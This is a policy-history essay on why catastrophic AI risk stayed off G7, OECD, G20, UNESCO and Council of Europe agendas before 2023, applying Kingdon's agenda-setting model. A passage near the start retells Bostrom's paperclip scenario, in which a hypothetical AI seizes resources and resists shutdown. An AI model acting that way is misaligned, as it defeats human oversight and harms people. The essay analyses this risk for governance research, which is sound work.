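# Why catastrophic AI risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas before 2023

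## What governments discussed about AI from 2016 to 2022

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of diplomacy in 2016. Over the next six years, governments discussed it in the G7, the G20, the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, and produced several sets of principles, a new partnership and the groundwork for a treaty. Their texts deal with privacy, discrimination, jobs, transparency and economic growth. They contain almost nothing about the possibility of AI escaping human control or causing human extinction, although famous scientists had warned of this before the first of these meetings. In 2023, these dangers were discussed at an international summit and in the UN Security Council within a few months of each other.

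Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of civilisational collapse or human extinction. One route to such harm is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Another is deliberate misuse, such as using AI to design a pathogen. Fears about loss of control usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Nobody had built one by 2022, so any official who wanted to raise the subject had to ask colleagues to spend time on a hypothetical system.

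### Mentions, agendas and decisions

The intergovernmental agenda consists of the subjects that states formally take up together in a meeting, a negotiation or a joint text. A subject can come up in official business without reaching the agenda, and one that reaches it can stay there for years without a decision.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, went through all of these steps. The dates are in *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, mentioned the matter in a report. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, then agreed to hold a meeting of experts in 2014, which put it on the agenda. They took until 2019 to adopt eleven guiding principles. In 2021 their group of government experts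 met for twenty days and adopted no substantive report. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, as Kane points out in an essay for the Carnegie Council.

### The warnings before 2016

The worry about machines beyond human control predates diplomacy on AI by half a century. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary sceptical of the danger, traces the worry to I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

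Most later readers know the version in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that developers give a very capable system the goal of making paper clips. More resources mean more paper clips, so the system takes resources away from everything else. People would then try to switch it off, and it would resist because it can't make paper clips while it is off. This resistance follows from the goal, so nobody has to build in malice or a wish to survive. A system much more capable than the people opposing it would probably prevail. Almost any other goal would lead to the same conflict.

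In the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote for a general audience that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". That December, Hawking told the BBC that the development of full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) also reported his reasoning that such a system would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans could not compete because their biological evolution is slow.

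On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The total later passed 11,000. The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, the president of AAAI (the main American association of AI researchers), and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed press coverage in thirteen outlets, including the BBC, CNBC and The Telegraph.

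Signing the first letter did not mean predicting catastrophe. The signatories wrote in mild terms of "avoiding potential pitfalls" and of systems that "must do what we want them to do", and they did not mention extinction. They asked for research and made no request to governments. A second open letter from the same institute, in July 2015, did include a request that states could act on, but it concerned only weapons. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

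By 2016 the idea of catastrophic AI risk was easy to find in a bestselling book, in newspapers and in a letter signed by leading figures in the field. A small community of researchers, institutes and funders had also formed to work on it. Ignorance of the idea can therefore explain little of why it stayed off intergovernmental agendas in the years that followed.

### From Takamatsu to the OECD principles

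People already feared losing control of AI when the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, first discussed it. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported, two weeks before the ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, that the Japanese government planned to propose common international rules for AI research, which developers would have to follow. The newspaper linked the plan to forecasts that AI would exceed the human brain by 2045 and to growing demand for ways to stop AI programs "running out of control and harming humans".

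Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed research guidelines for AI at the G7 meeting on 29 and 30 April 2016. Tsuchiya (2018), in a presentation at a UN forum on the information society, says the guidelines had eight tentative principles and would be "non-regulatory and non-binding". At the closing press conference, Takaichi said people expected AI to "some day match human intelligence" (G7, 2016). She concluded that the G7 should make sure AI contributed to human prosperity and should work on principles for its development.

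Very little of this reached the ministers' joint declaration. The G7 (2016) named AI in only one of its 34 paragraphs, paragraph 27, which lists it with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics as a technology whose development the ministers wished to encourage. It is unclear how far the other ministers accepted the Japanese plan. Tsuchiya reports that they agreed to it, but in *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), issued on the day the meeting ended, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote "agreed" for many other items and only "proposed" for the one on AI. Human-level AI had been mentioned at a press conference and AI in general had been on the agenda, but the ministers had at most decided to keep discussing it.

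From about 2016 to 2021, official AI diplomacy mostly produced non-binding lists of principles. The most influential list came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies that sets policy standards for its members. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form a group of experts. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's governing council adopted the result on 22 May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

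Its five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, and that those who build or run AI should respect human rights and democratic values, be open about how their systems work, keep those systems safe and secure, and answer for the results.

The principle on safety is written in the language of product safety. Under it, systems should work properly in normal use and foreseeable misuse and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A broad reading could cover loss of control, such as a system that resists shutdown, but the drafters did not extend it to such cases.

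Forty-two countries, including the United States but not China, signed the OECD's recommendation on AI, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). China joined through the G20, which brings the G7 countries together with large emerging economies. G20 ministers met in Japan on 8 and 9 June 2019 and adopted the OECD's five principles as the non-binding G20 AI Principles, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* reported. Heads of government welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month.

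### A partnership, a global text and the European track

Canada and France also wanted a standing body of experts. According to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the two governments announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, gave it a mandate that December, and brought it, now called a partnership, to the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the partnership on 15 June 2020 (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020). They set up four working groups, none with safety in its title, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They asked the experts to look first into uses of AI against COVID-19.

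UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, involved many more states. Its *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records two rounds of negotiation, in April and June 2021, with around 300 participants from 102 member states. The United States, not a member at the time, attended as an observer. The General Conference adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published 2022) on 23 November 2021. Member states apply it voluntarily. It covers eleven areas of policy action, including data, gender, culture, health and the environment. Its passage on scope describes a long-term challenge to humans' "special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for dignity and self-understanding. This is a serious concern, but a different one from human survival.

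The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU that then had 47 members, was the only one of these bodies moving towards a binding treaty. On 17 May 2019, its foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. A preparatory committee took up the question under a mandate that ran from 11 September 2019 to the end of 2021, set out in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019). The committee adopted a feasibility study on 17 December 2020 and a list of possible elements for the framework in December 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page. Its mandate limited the work to the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A successor committee started in 2022 and drafted the treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

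The EU can make law for its member states, so its work was more detailed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed an expert group to advise on its AI strategy, and the group published ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Seven requirements follow from these principles, the first of which is human agency and oversight. The group finished its work in July 2020.

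On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), which sorts specific uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. According to the Commission's press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Act would ban "social scoring" of citizens by governments and toys with voice assistants that encourage children to do dangerous things. Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assists in surgery would count as high-risk and carry strict obligations. Sorting by use is a sensible way to regulate a surgical robot, but it fits catastrophic risk badly. A general system that people cannot shut down is dangerous whatever its owner bought it for, and a scheme based on uses has no obvious level for it.

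### What changed in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, calling on laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments" and asking whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. On 18 July Britain convened the first meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. On 1 and 2 November it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the agenda included a formal session on loss of control, a possibility that governments had left out of nearly every joint text of the previous seven years. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four categories of risk that the delegates discussed: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects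 of AI as it spreads through society. China attended, as did eight other countries outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership. The delegates regarded existing systems as "relatively easily controlled" and saw no existential risk in them.

Several causes could account for the earlier silence, and more than one may have been at work:

- Nobody had a concrete proposal ready for governments to adopt when a chance came.
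- Officials considered the risk speculative and distant.
- Ethics and fairness took up the attention that governments had for AI.
- Drafters removed language on control and long-term risk from texts that had once contained it.
- The people who warned of catastrophe were in a weak position to influence diplomats.
- Officials were afraid of ridicule.
- National rivalry discouraged cooperation, and the separate talks on weapons drew off the discussion of dangerous AI.
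- Before ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, AI progress had not surprised officials in a form they could try for themselves.

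## How often catastrophic AI risk appeared in official texts

Governments were nearly silent about catastrophic AI risk before 2023, but a few official texts did raise it. These explanations all assume that governments were silent, but a good explanation also has to account for those texts.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN Digital Library for mentions of existential risks, meaning dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) reported 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. The rest covered every other danger and existential risk as a general category, so AI accounted for at most 30 mentions and probably far fewer. On the blog of Adapt Research, Boyd's firm, the two concluded that risks of human extinction had not received appropriate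 attention in international governance.

A keyword count like this can be too low or too high. It can miss a delegate who warned of machines that nobody could switch off but never used the words "extinction" or "existential risk". It can also pick up loose uses of "existential", which diplomats often apply to threats against a single country. A remark in one ambassador's speech counts as much as a line in a resolution that every member state approved. Most importantly, much of the early diplomacy on AI took place outside the UN, in the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, so a search of the UN's library is weak evidence about what governments agreed in those bodies.

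A second study, *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024, a reprint of a 2019 report), used a method that depends less on vocabulary. Rhodes and Kemp looked for treaties, organisations and expert networks that dealt with each of eight hazards. Under AI, they considered cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and "high-level machine intelligence", a term close to AGI. They found two minor instruments on cyberwarfare and a forum on autonomous weapons that had produced no regulation. They found nothing on high-level machine intelligence, and called it the most neglected area of international AI law. There was plenty of other activity on AI, including a standards committee and annual summits run by the UN's telecommunications agency, but they judged that none of it covered the catastrophic cases. Rhodes and Kemp worked at CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk,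 so they had some reason to emphasise gaps, but they could hardly have overlooked a treaty on AGI.

### What the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO adopted

Even without a treaty, governments could have mentioned catastrophic AI risk in the non-binding texts they adopted. The OECD's 2019 recommendation comes close to the subject in three places.

In the preamble, governments recognised that future AI applications and their implications "may be hard to foresee". The rest of the clause is about trust, which they wanted so that people would adopt AI. In the principle on human rights and democratic values, they asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In that context, the phrase most naturally means that a person should be able to decide matters affecting people's rights, rather than that people should be able to stop a machine that resists. The remaining passage is the clause against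 "unreasonable safety risk".

That clause is narrower than it may sound. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a guide to the principle, refers readers to existing laws, in areas such as consumer protection, that already identify unreasonable safety risks. It gives cars and home appliances as examples of products that poor digital security can make unsafe.

Ordinary safety rules of this kind rely on correcting faults after they are found. When a product proves faulty, investigators trace the cause and the company repairs or recalls it. Under the 2019 recommendation, AI developers and operators should similarly keep records of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can analyse a system's outcomes afterwards. They should also manage risks continuously, including those related to privacy, digital security, safety and bias. This approach is useful when a system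 misreads X-rays or rejects the wrong job applicants, but it depends on people still being able to correct the system once they have found the fault. They could not do so if they had lost control of it, and extinction would leave nobody to investigate. A government could follow every safety clause in the recommendation without considering loss of control or extinction.

Later changes to the same text show the gap more clearly. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 governments replaced this with "explicit or implicit objectives". In May 2024 they added a clause on systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". Under the clause as now published, mechanisms should ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission such systems. By then the OECD was also gathering governments' views on the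 top risks of advanced AI, which it set out in its review of the recommendation (OECD, 2024).

The 2024 clause is still mild, and it would apply to a faulty warehouse robot as well as to an AGI. But it is about keeping control of AI, and governments accepted it in the same organisation and the same kind of non-binding text as in 2019, so the format can't explain why the 2019 text lacked such language.

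The G20 (2019) took its AI principles from the OECD, so their omission of loss of control is not independent evidence. The main difference is in the endorsement. Ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, a weaker formula that covers international cooperation on AI. *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy (Annex "G20 AI Principles")*, a provisional entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists bias, explainability and privacy among the risk factors its editors assigned to the text, and discrimination and violations of rights as the only harms.

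Of the three texts, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has the wording closest to that of a paper on catastrophic AI risk. Its member states agreed that a human should make the final decision where the impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where lives are at stake. They also wrote that people may choose to "cede control in limited contexts" to an AI system, but that responsibility stays with humans. Both passages are about delegation, as when a hospital or court lets software make a decision that its staff could have made. The passage on irreversible impact leads straight into a rule against social scoring and mass surveillance. The member states did not discuss an AI system taking control that nobody gave it, or harm that is irreversible for humanity as a whole.

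None of the three texts mentions superintelligence, AGI or human extinction.

### AI on the lists of disasters

Catastrophic AI risk was mostly missing from governments' principles for AI, and AI was also mostly missing from the lists they keep of possible disasters.

The Sendai Framework, adopted by states in 2015, is the main UN agreement on disasters. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, pointed out that it does not mention global catastrophic or existential risks. UN and scientific bodies later compiled a list of 302 hazards to help governments apply the framework. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) identified hazards on that list that could grow into global catastrophes, including problems with the Internet of Things, such as insecure household devices. It listed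 AI under missing and underrepresented drivers of global risk.

These lists show that several other extreme risks were neglected much as AI was. Boyd and Wilson noted that Britain's public register of national risks included nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a large nuclear war and starve people far from the fighting. Rhodes and Kemp found that solar geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, also had little or no governance. Governments did have arrangements for nuclear weapons, climate change and asteroids, though these were often weak.

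### The exceptions of 2021 and 2022

On 10 September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published "Our Common Agenda", a report of recommendations on the UN's future that member states had requested a year earlier. Its language was unexpectedly strong, according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021), a post on a forum about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good. Guterres wrote of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" and proposed a regular report on global risks, a laboratory for studying the future, and an emergency platform that would bring leaders together in a major crisis.

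Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose 2020 book *The Precipice* is about existential risk, probably influenced this language in part. The UN asked him to contribute as an outside expert. According to finm and ab, he stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should start to address risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. The pandemic probably contributed too, since Guterres presented it as a reason to prepare for a wider range of disasters.

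The report was much vaguer about AI itself. Guterres suggested that a future agreement on digital technology might include "regulation of artificial intelligence to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values". Researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend, but finm and ab thought the similar wording might be a coincidence. In a post for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, Boyd and Wilson quoted a different part of the report, where Guterres listed what the next extreme event might be: a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack, a nuclear event, an environmental disaster, or "technological or scientific developments gone awry". AI could fall under the last item, but he did not name it there. He also called large-scale disinformation an "existential risk", which finm and ab considered a misuse of the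 term. The report never clearly described AI as an existential risk.

The British government was far more direct. Its National AI Strategy, published on 22 September 2021, is a ten-year plan mostly about investment, skills and regulation. In the governance section, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would mean for Britain and the world. They gave officials some modest related tasks, such as coordinating an assessment of long-term AI safety across government. The concern did not extend to every department. Two months after the strategy, Boyd and Wilson found that the national risk register mentioned AI only once, in passing.

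In the United States, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess risks that could cause human extinction or set back civilisation worldwide. It lists threats from emerging technologies but does not name AI. Officials included AI when they commissioned the assessment, and RAND (2024) examined it alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act became law a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT did not prompt the bill, which two senators had introduced in June 2022.

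Some earlier official texts touched on the risk in smaller ways. Japan's 2016 draft guidelines included a principle of controllability, the EU expert group's guidelines mentioned long-term concerns in a footnote, and a 2016 White House report considered general AI.

### How strong the claim of absence is

Some officials knew of catastrophic AI risk and wrote about it, as the British strategy shows. But in the main forums for AI diplomacy, states appear to have adopted no joint text between 2016 and 2022 that named loss of control or extinction by AI as a danger. A delegate's remark in the record of a UN meeting would not contradict this, because it is not a joint text.

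The exceptions fit the narrower claim because states did not jointly write any of them. The British strategy, the American Act and the White House report are national documents. "Our Common Agenda" came from the UN's Secretary-General and contained only proposals, which member states could ignore. Japan's principle was one government's suggestion, and the EU footnote came from appointed experts. National documents can also carry less authority than they appear to. *Global existential risks*, a May 2023 briefing by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, includes "uncontrolled or misaligned artificial intelligence" among such risks, but it carries a notice that its content does not necessarily represent the government's views.

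Catastrophic AI risk could get into a document that one government or one office controlled, but it went no further. An explanation in which officials ignored the risk altogether would not account for those documents. The greatest difficulty seems to have been getting the subject into texts that many states had to accept.

The three main exceptions all began between September 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Some governments were becoming more interested by then, so ChatGPT may have sped up a change that was already under way.

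A general reluctance among governments to address extreme and unfamiliar dangers would explain why supervolcanoes and nuclear winter were missing from the agenda along with AI. But it would not explain why AI reached a summit and the Security Council in 2023 while supervolcanoes remained off the agenda. Causes specific to AI, such as the competing attention to ethics and fairness, do not explain why geoengineering was missing as well. Most likely, a general reluctance kept all of these subjects off the agenda, and something particular to AI later overcame it.

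## Kingdon's model of agenda-setting and the lack of a ready proposal

John Kingdon's 1984 book on the US federal government, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, offers one of the most widely used accounts of why governments leave a known danger alone for years and then take it up within months. His model, now called the multiple streams framework, distinguishes recognizing a problem from having a proposal to address it. Officials may believe a danger is real and still do nothing because nobody has given them a proposal to adopt.

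Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), they argued that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Someone may favour a solution for years before finding a problem to attach it to.

Kingdon also assumed that decision-makers have very little time for each subject and that most subjects are ambiguous. More information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) borrowed an example from the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis: officials can learn from research how AIDS spreads and still not know whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. AI was ambiguous in the same way, because no fact about an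 AI system could settle whether it was a matter for trade ministers, human rights lawyers or generals.

### Three streams and a window

Kingdon divided politics into three streams, which Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, describe step by step.

The problem stream contains conditions that people might come to see as problems. Officials learn of these conditions from indicators, such as the unemployment rate, from focusing events, such as a severe accident, and from feedback on existing programmes. Somebody still has to persuade them that a condition calls for government action. Before 2023, no official statistic measured catastrophic AI risk, no AI catastrophe had happened, and governments had no programme on it whose failures they could learn from.

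In the policy stream, specialists develop, criticise and combine proposals. Kingdon called this mixture a "primeval soup". Proposals have a better chance of surviving if they are technically feasible, affordable, in line with the specialists' values and likely to win a majority. The specialists also spend years "softening up" officials, so that the idea is already familiar when there is a chance to adopt it.

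The politics stream consists of who governs, what parties and interest groups want, and the national mood, meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it.

A policy entrepreneur is a person who spends time and reputation to join a problem to a proposal. They can do this during a policy window, a short period when a subject can move onto the agenda. A crisis, a change of government or a swing in the national mood can open a window. A new proposal can't open one by itself, so on this model even an excellent draft treaty on AI would have had to wait for a window to open.

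In Kingdon's model, a subject rises on the agenda only if officials see a problem, a workable proposal exists, politics is receptive, and an entrepreneur joins the three while a window is open. As an invented example, if each of the three streams was ready half the time, a window was open half the time, and all four were independent, they would coincide only one-sixteenth of the time, even with an entrepreneur always available. A subject could therefore stay off the agenda for years without anyone working to keep it off. The model also complicates any explanation of AI's absence from the agenda, because finding that one condition was missing doesn't establish that the others were present.

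Herweg and colleagues are a little more cautious. They treat readiness in all three streams as necessary, but say only that a policy window makes success more likely, and that a subject may fail to reach the agenda even when everything is ready.

### Applying the model to bodies without voters

Scholars have used Kingdon's model hundreds of times, and Daniel Schiff has applied it to US documents on AI policy. But most intergovernmental bodies differ a good deal from the American government. Jakobsson is one of the few researchers who have adapted the model to the UN, in *How Climate‐Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010* (2021).

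She made three main changes. Because international bodies can rarely legislate, the proposal may be a non-binding text, and a declaration of intent can count as success. The national mood becomes a "public mood", meaning the values and concerns by which officials and organisations, as well as the public, judge a new subject. A change of government still matters, because new governments want different things from international meetings, but a change at the head of an international organisation matters too.

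Deciding by consensus also changes the politics stream. In a legislature, a majority can outvote the rest, but in the G20 or the OECD, one reluctant state can remove a sentence that all the others would have signed. Herweg and colleagues expect a government to act when a problem threatens its re-election, but these bodies have no electorate to put that pressure on them. National leaders answer to voters at home, if at all, and few of those voters were asking about AGI.

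On the other hand, some policy windows become easier to predict. The G20 has a new chair each year and no permanent secretariat, and the chair's government strongly influences what the others discuss. An interested chair can do much of a policy entrepreneur's work. A subject can also reach the international agenda from a single country or region. Rietig's *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics* traces how European policies on energy security and climate influenced the international agenda, and how international commitments then influenced policy in Europe.

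Jakobsson's own case, migration caused by climate change, resembles that of AI in that it long remained a technical subject. A UN report introduced the idea of "environmental refugees" in 1985, but the issue began to rise on the intergovernmental agenda only in 2007. It then rose quickly, and in 2010 states included a paragraph on it in the Cancún Adaptation Framework, a UN climate agreement.

To find out why it took so long, Jakobsson interviewed 23 practitioners and five academics. They described changes in every stream. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had shown how disasters displace people, and in 2007 the UN's climate science panel named migration as a major consequence of warming. Humanitarian organisations formed a joint group in 2008 and agreed to present the subject as part of adapting to climate change. Public interest in the climate had grown after Al Gore's 2006 film, and Guterres,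 then head of the UN refugee agency, had begun to advocate for the issue. The 1990s also had disasters and alarming predictions, but the public cared less about the climate, and the advocates were few and uncoordinated.

Predictions of mass migration into rich countries helped get politicians' attention, although many of the advocates disliked these predictions. States adopted a much milder text, which invited them to improve "understanding, coordination and cooperation" on displacement and migration. The advocates succeeded partly because they knew that an adaptation agreement was coming up for negotiation. Nobody had to design a new organisation or solve climate migration first. By the same standard, one sentence on loss of control in the OECD or G20 principles would have been a success for the people worried about AI.

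### The G20 in Osaka, stream by stream

The G20 summit in Osaka on 28 and 29 June 2019 was a good opportunity to add such a sentence. AI was on the agenda, and the chair was Japan, whose ministers had raised the possibility of human-level AI at the G7 three years earlier.

Little in the problem stream pointed to catastrophe. The obvious focusing event was the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Perry and Uuk call it a "Sputnik moment" that set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. Such an event can make governments want to catch up as easily as it can make them worry about control, as the comparison with the first Soviet satellite suggests. Even people who used dramatic language about AI tended to go on to discuss economic problems. Adedigba's (2019) paper for the summit, *Artificial Intelligence*,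 has the subtitle "The End of the World as We Know it?" but discusses lost jobs and retraining.

The policy stream already contained a finished text, the OECD's AI principles, which were 17 days old when the G20's ministers met at Tsukuba to prepare the summit's digital work. Several G20 members had already accepted the wording in the OECD, and the ministers adopted it. *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, described this as the G20's first agreement on AI principles.

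Advocates on other AI subjects had also tailored proposals to the G20. A year earlier, T20 Argentina's *Building on the Hamburg Statement and The G20 Roadmap For Digitalization*, a brief from the network of think tanks that advises the group, had proposed principles for AI in the workplace. It tied them to documents the G20 had already adopted and suggested two ways the G20 could adopt them. The ministers seem to have had no comparable text on catastrophic AI risk before them.

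The politics stream was mostly about trade. According to the chairs' statement from Tsukuba, reprinted by Ibaraki Prefecture, many ministers expressed serious concerns about trade tensions. Maruyama (2019) reported in *G20 leaders’ joint declaration again omits ‘protectionism’* that the leaders left "protectionism" out of their summit declaration but acknowledged that tensions had intensified. They also failed to renew the mandate of a forum on surplus steel, although the international trade union body ITUC had expected them to. Diplomats already arguing over established trade language had good reason to avoid a new dispute about hypothetical AI systems.

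Project DISCO's *Japan, G20 Shine Spotlight on Digital Trade* describes how Japan used its year as G20 chair to promote its favourite proposal, "Data Free Flow with Trust", a plan for moving data across borders under rules that everyone could rely on. *Outcome Documents*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists other papers the leaders had to approve, on infrastructure, taxation of the digital economy, ageing and health financing. In the first sentence of their declaration, the G20 (2019) leaders said they had met to address "major global economic challenges". Loss of control over AI would have been an odd subject for such a meeting unless a government had insisted on it, and none is known to have done so.

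In Kingdon's terms, a policy window was open for AI at the G20's Osaka summit, where leaders adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. On this account, catastrophic AI risk was not recognised as a problem, and it had no written proposal, no sponsor and probably no receptive audience.

### Whether the model can be wrong

This account of Osaka is plausible but somewhat suspect, because Kingdon's model could have explained the opposite outcome equally well. If the ministers had added a sentence about keeping AI under human control, AlphaGo would have counted as the focusing event, Japan's 2016 principle of controllability as the proposal, and a Japanese chair as the receptive politics.

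The main criticism of Kingdon's model is that researchers can use it in a way that no outcome could disprove. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) think its flexibility is one reason for its lasting appeal, but they ask whether researchers can get beyond "a flexible metaphor" and identify what each element is and what it causes. The problem is worst with policy windows, because a researcher can conclude that a window must have been open if a subject rises on the agenda, and closed if it doesn't. Quantitative tests are also rare, as organisers of a panel at the International Public Policy Association noted in a call for papers.

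Some scholars have tried to fix this by writing hypotheses that evidence from cases could contradict. Herweg and colleagues, writing about autocracies, expect people to be more willing to present a condition as a problem if the government's own policies didn't cause it, since officials may fear punishment for reporting a failure. They also expect this to happen more often in areas that the ruler has delegated to someone else, who can take the blame. Such hypotheses only partly solve the problem. Critics have questioned whether the three streams are really independent, and Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a conceptual device, so the streams need only flow as if they were independent.

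The same kind of test is possible for AI. If the lack of a ready proposal kept catastrophic AI risk off the agenda, the literature from before 2023 should contain nothing that a group of states could have signed, and the breakthrough of 2023 should have followed the arrival of a better proposal. Both predictions can be checked without knowing whether a policy window was open.

### What researchers had proposed to states

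Ideas were plentiful. *International AI Institutions*, a September 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, covered 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI, many of which predated ChatGPT.

The most ambitious writers wanted an authority that could stop dangerous projects. In 2013 Grant Wilson proposed a treaty on emerging technologies under which a body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a line of research. If so, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a global watchdog that would track AGI projects and have legal authority to halt unlawful ones. Nindler proposed an enforcement agency that the UN Security Council could back with military force in extreme cases. Turchin and colleagues described their version as equivalent to a world government for containing AI.

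These proposals included specific powers, but they did badly on Kingdon's criteria for survival. Governments would have had to open their laboratories, possibly including military ones, to outsiders because of a system that nobody had built. It was also unclear how inspectors would find a secret project. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium, but Perry and Uuk, citing the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, note that AI doesn't require special equipment.

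Control of computing power is a partial answer. The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But this idea had hardly been developed into a proposal for states by the end of 2022. Maas and Villalobos discuss two such proposals, Balwit's for an international registry of advanced chips and Shavit's for monitoring the use of computing power, and both date from 2023.

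Erdélyi and Goldsmith asked for much less in 2018. They proposed an International AI Organisation, based in a neutral country, where governments would discuss AI and set non-binding standards. States could have founded it without giving up any power. But Perry and Uuk point out that it was not aimed at the risks of AGI, although it might have grown to cover them.

During Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency in 2020, Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach proposed to the G20, in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee to coordinate work against "cyber-physical threats and long-term structural imbalances". According to the Global Solutions Initiative's summary, the G20 would have needed a more permanent structure to run the committee, so they suggested starting with an informal forum. A willing chair could have convened that forum quite easily, but few ministers would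 have understood "long-term structural imbalances" to include human extinction.

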